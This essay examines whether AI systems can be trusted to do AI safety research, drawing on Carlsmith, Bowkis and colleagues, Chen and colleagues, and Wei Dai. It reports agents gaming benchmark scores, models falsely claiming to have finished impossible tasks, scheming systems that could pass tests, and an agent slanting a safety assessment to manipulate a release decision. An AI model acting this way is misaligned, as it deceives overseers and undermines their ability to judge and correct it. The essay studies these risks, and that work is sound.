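The overseer can also look for contradictions and unacceptable implications, but two philosophers with opposite views of personal identity could both pass these checks. The only evidence left is a judge's opinion of the premises. Planted essays can't show how reliable that opinion is, because such a test needs a known answer and the truth of these premises is in dispute.

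## Can AI safety research be handed to AI if parts of it cannot be judged?

A company that has built a more capable AI system has to decide whether to release it, and part of that decision depends on judgments that nobody can check against a known answer. Disputes about personal identity also depend on such judgments, but philosophers can leave those disputes open for another century, while the company has to decide fairly soon.

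Several researchers have proposed that AI systems do most of the research behind such decisions. The main reason, according to Carlsmith, is that once AI speeds up the work of making AI more capable, safety research by humans would fall behind, because people are slow and few. He wants to build AI that can do every part of safety research at least as well as top human experts. Following Leike, he calls such an AI an "alignment MVP," after the business term "minimum viable product." He argues that it can't be harder to build than a safe superintelligence (a safe AI far more capable than any human), and that it would help people build one.

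### From one system to the next

Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a chain. People first confirm that an initial system, Agent 0, isn't scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Agent 0 then helps them study Agent 1, Agent 1 helps them study Agent 2, and so on, with people doing less of the work each time. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the system, and it helps study its successor.

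At first the agents would write code, run experiments and look for misbehaviour, while people chose the questions and put the assessment together. Later the agents would also propose research directions, invent new measures of safety and write more of the assessments, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people. Human researchers would then be in much the same position as a funding body that reads reports from the projects it pays for.

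The most direct experiment would be to give a new system real power and see whether it abuses it, but nobody can run that safely. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests or trials on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how much these reveal about the new system. Suppose a system tells the truth in 10,000 test conversations. It may be honest, or it may lie only when it has a lot to gain and won't be caught, and another thousand conversations of the same kind wouldn't help show which. Somebody has to argue about what sort of goals the training is likely to have produced, and combine that argument with the other evidence into a single probability that the system would abuse power.

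### Starting with what experiments can test

Carlsmith accepts that this last step is partly conceptual research, which experiments and formal methods can do little to check. His cautious optimism depends on doing the work in the right order. Much current safety research is experimental, such as a 2025 study he cites, which found that models trained to write insecure code became notably misaligned. He thinks people can evaluate such work about as well as they evaluate physics or biology. In some ways it is easier to evaluate, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings and rerun it quickly, as often as they like.

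Once AI can do experimental safety research, Carlsmith would have it test ways of evaluating everything else. In a test much like sandwiching, a developer could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other specialties to reproduce them with the model's help. Researchers could test forecasting by training a model only on data from before a certain date, or by having it predict events in a simulated civilisation. They could also study how a model's behaviour changes between easy tasks and harder ones that people can still check, and use the pattern to predict its behaviour on tasks they can't check.

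Carlsmith addresses the worry that the plan is circular because building an AI that does conceptual research seems to require good conceptual research. He replies that people could build an AI physicist without doing much physics themselves. He expects a safe superintelligence to need conceptual advances that nobody can test at the time, but he is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't need major ones. He also allows for people to read the research as it appears and intervene when they find a problem, though this only helps with problems they can find.

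Experiments like these would probably improve oversight considerably, but a method could pass them all and still fail on a disputed premise about how minds form goals.

### Ten faults that benchmarks can measure

The first part of Carlsmith's plan has begun to work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, spend about half an hour training the model, and receive a score based on three to five benchmarks. It could see the other agents' results but not the test questions.

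For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven, as they acknowledge, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, so the agents seem to need little guidance when they have a score to raise.

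In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version. This is a small working example of one system helping to make its successor safer.

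These results are good evidence that AI can do experimental safety research once somebody has identified a fault and built a way to measure it. The agents didn't have to decide which faults matter most, whether the benchmarks capture them, or whether the corrected model is safe to release. Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that new or rare faults may have no benchmark to improve on. In TASTE, where models had to choose between safety proposals without a benchmark score, the best model barely beat guessing.

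Even here, the scores needed some interpretation. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could detect only large drops. The reported methods made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and still passed because the margins of error were wide. The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision about what counted as cheating, so the figure leaves out any cheating it failed to recognise in the work of other copies of itself.

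### Convincing and wrong without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues consider what could go wrong even if no agent is scheming. The agents might produce papers with unnoticed errors, or people might combine sound papers into an unsound assessment. Either would be worse than an obvious failure, because developers who know they haven't solved the problem can still hold the system back.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. One reason is that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers miss. An agent may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested what the test is about. Models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could also leak in ways that a human reviewer would never check. Some AI-written arguments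 may rely on concepts that people can't follow. Agents can also write far more papers than people can read carefully. If they invent a flawed measure of safety, the flaw will affect every later study that uses it.

This is an argument, not a measured result, and some parts are stronger than others. The point about approval has experimental support, at least from Wen and colleagues' programming task. Unfamiliar mistakes are less clearly a disadvantage. Agents that share habits will probably repeat a mistake often enough for somebody to notice it, and once somebody has spotted one revealing file name, a simple program can search every other project for the same mistake. Reviewers would have more papers to check, but AI reviewers could also read more of them.

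Current models already give false reports of success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. The testers knew these reports were false because they had made the tasks impossible. A researcher who didn't know whether the tasks were possible would have had to investigate each report.

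In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. Carlsmith's comparison with biology depends on this. Bowkis and colleagues reply that the comparison may fail for safety assessments, because the first sign of a mistake could be a released system causing a catastrophe. Their reply applies mainly to the final assessment, since researchers can repeat and correct the experiments behind it before anyone releases a system. Carlsmith agrees that the final assessment needs conceptual judgment, but he is more hopeful that better tools will help people make that judgment well.

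### Ten findings and one assumption

Combining evidence from several papers is difficult even if every paper is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next system isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose each finding is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming, and the developer begins with even odds. If the findings are independent, the odds multiply, so ten findings give odds of 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of safety. The chance that the system is scheming is then about 0.002%. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption, so that the first result determines the other nine, together they provide only as much evidence as one. The odds are then 3 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 25%.

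Real findings will usually fall somewhere in between. Say that all ten assume the system behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. If that is true, they count as ten separate findings. If it is false, a scheming system would pass as often as a safe one, and the results are uninformative. Let f be the probability that the assumption is false. Then

odds in favour of safety = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / 3¹⁰)

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Odds in favour of safety | Chance of scheming |
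|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002% |
| 1% | about 100 to 1 | 1% |
| 10% | about 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 33% | about 3 to 1 | 25% |

If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, the first five findings bring the odds to 9.6 to 1. The next five raise them to 10 to 1, and a thousand more would leave them there. The developer would gain much more by testing the assumption itself, because reducing the doubt about it from 10% to 1% would raise the odds to 100 to 1. The developer can only do this if somebody has noticed that the papers share an assumption.

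AI-written research may share more assumptions than human research, since the agents can be copies of one model. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy took the same basic approach, as did 95% of those for reducing power-seeking. This similarity did little harm in that study because the benchmarks showed which methods worked. But an overseer who counted hundreds of similar studies as separate evidence of safety could be badly overconfident. Human reviewers may also share biases, and so may the methods the whole field uses.

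Comparing papers in pairs won't reveal every connection between them. If you toss two coins and note how each lands and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. The connections can also change as new systems are developed. Several papers might rely on the assumption that a system can't deliberately influence its own training, and their conclusions would all fail if a new system learned to do so.

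An overseer could avoid some of this by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever picked them, possibly an AI agent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead having an agent design a small set of new studies, chosen so that another agent could predict the rest of the research from them. People could check a small set more thoroughly, but nobody has yet shown that this approach works. Breaking the assessment into smaller questions, as in debate, doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to combine the answers and decide how much they depend on one another.

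### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Much of this would matter less if an AI trained on tasks with known answers also became good at tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for the idea that training on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks might achieve this.

There is some evidence for it. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*

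A 2025 source cites several studies in which training a model to reason also helped with tasks that don't seem to need reasoning. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in both directions. They gave copies of a small model the same amount of training on different material. They rewarded some copies for correct answers, while another copy answered ordinary chat requests and was rewarded by a reward model trained on human preferences.

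| Training | Maths problems correct | Chat score, AlpacaEval | Chat score, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths with checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many subjects with checked answers | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Chat requests with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on maths made the model much better at chat, but training on chat helped far more. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions still didn't close the gap, scoring 30.3% and 65.0% on the two chat benchmarks. The gains carried over better in the other direction. The model trained on chat did almost as well at maths as the one trained on maths.

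The chat scores come from an AI judge that compares pairs of answers, so they measure something closer to approval than to correctness. Length and formatting didn't explain the gap in the study, but a more persuasive answer could still win without being more accurate. The study is fairly good evidence that some skills carry over to open-ended work, but much weaker evidence that a model trained on proofs would reach true conclusions in philosophy.

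In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting a model to separate true statements from false ones when people can't supply the answers. One method was to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then apply it to harder material. Other methods used no answers at all.

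The researchers made the harder material more like real work. In some maths problems, a character in the prompt agreed with one of the two proposed solutions, which might be wrong. In a set of political statements, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning even when the task was to judge factual accuracy. Another set mixed maths solutions with claims about what society ought to do, to test whether the methods would give confident answers on the maths and uncertain ones on the politics. No method was reliable on any of the three kinds of challenge the researchers posed, and combining methods helped only partly.

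Those experiments used older models that answered without reasoning first, so current systems may do better. But the failures are relevant to philosophy, where an argument's familiarity or political leaning may be much easier to detect than its truth.

Bowkis and colleagues add a more basic objection. Suppose a developer trains an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design a better one. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn only to predict the results of flawed tests. The developer can't find out by scoring the agent's new designs, because nobody knows how to score them. Carlsmith's experiments with easier and harder checkable tasks could make a good outcome more likely, but moving to uncheckable tasks would still be an extrapolation.

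### Can philosophy wait?

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith argues that AI systems will need to do philosophy in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. People learn what honesty or harm means from familiar cases, and AI systems will have to apply those concepts to very unfamiliar ones. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, particularly in ethics. Two people who start with the same values could extend them differently and disagree about whether to use pigs in medical experiments. An AI might extend them in a way that neither would accept.

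Carlsmith separates the ability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the ability by default, and in 2025 he already thought the best models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He is more worried that a system might know how humans would reason about a case but reason differently anyway.

But he doesn't think developers must solve this before they can use AI safely. Nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to recognise that an AI shouldn't kill people, escape from its developer's control or lie about its motives. He would first build systems that don't do those things, then use them to help with the harder questions. One of his footnotes complicates this a little. An AI might start out committed to honesty, reflect on it, decide something else matters more, and begin deceiving people. Bad philosophy would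 have caused the deception, even though people would recognise it as wrong if they discovered it.

Wei Dai, who is self-taught in both AI and philosophy, commented that Carlsmith's essay understates the difficulty. Dai argues that human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and that there is no reliable standard to check it against. Philosophers disagree so much that many of their views and methods must be wrong. An AI might therefore look competent without having learned the parts that matter. Dai suspects that if AI became better than humans in most areas but remained poor at philosophy, it would by then be too late to stop.

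In an earlier post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai likened the problem to image generators drawing people with four or six fingers. Developers could expect to fix that eventually, because anyone can spot a bad hand, photographers can take more pictures, and anatomists understand how hands work. Philosophy has no equivalent of any of these. Dai later noted that image generators had become much better at hands. That fits the comparison, but it isn't evidence about philosophy, which is supposed to be the harder case.

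A commenter objected that people would notice if AI were bad at philosophy and wouldn't hand power to it, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do maths. The comparison assumes that bad philosophy is about as easy to recognise as bad maths, which Dai denies. The commenter also asked why philosophy needs special attention when AI could also produce bad economic policies that look good. Dai answered that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy, whereas people might use future technology to lock in mistaken values permanently.

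Carlsmith and Dai agree on quite a lot, including that philosophy gets no feedback from experiments. They disagree partly about timing. Carlsmith's claim about ability is most convincing for an AI that is better than humans at everything, which by definition includes philosophy. Dai worries about the period before that, when AI may be better than humans at most things but not at philosophy. Carlsmith acknowledges that the timing could matter. Recent progress gives some support to the order of events Dai worries about, because AI has solved famous problems in mathematics while philosophers such as Greco have yet to see comparable results in their field.

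Carlsmith and Dai also differ on how likely existing or foreseeable methods are to get good philosophy out of AI. Carlsmith expects real progress from expert examples, better oversight and studies of how models generalise. Dai finds the results of scalable oversight underwhelming so far and doesn't trust human evaluation once a much more capable system is optimising against it. *Can AI do philosophy?*, from the research group Forethought, offers further reasons for optimism, including that AI could presumably imitate whatever allows humans to know things about philosophy. A reader commented on Forethought's site that the right way to reason about checkable questions might be wrong for uncheckable ones. The author had already conceded this, but thought the proposed approach was about as close as we can get to the right answers. Even if that is true, an overseer still wouldn't know how close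 the approach comes.

The remaining disagreement is about whether philosophical mistakes can be corrected later. If they can, it makes sense to prevent obvious misconduct first and leave the rest for wiser systems. Carlsmith thinks most of these mistakes can be corrected later, but he makes an exception for manipulation. People don't have a clear account of when persuasion becomes manipulation, and a highly capable AI will be able to predict how listeners will respond to almost anything it says.

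This could affect safety research from the start. An agent that writes a safety assessment has to decide which results to put first and how much space to give the doubts. Suppose it could write two accurate versions, and it can predict that one will lead the developer to release the next system and the other will lead the developer to hold it back. The agent could ask the developer which version to write, but the answer might depend on how the agent explained the choice.
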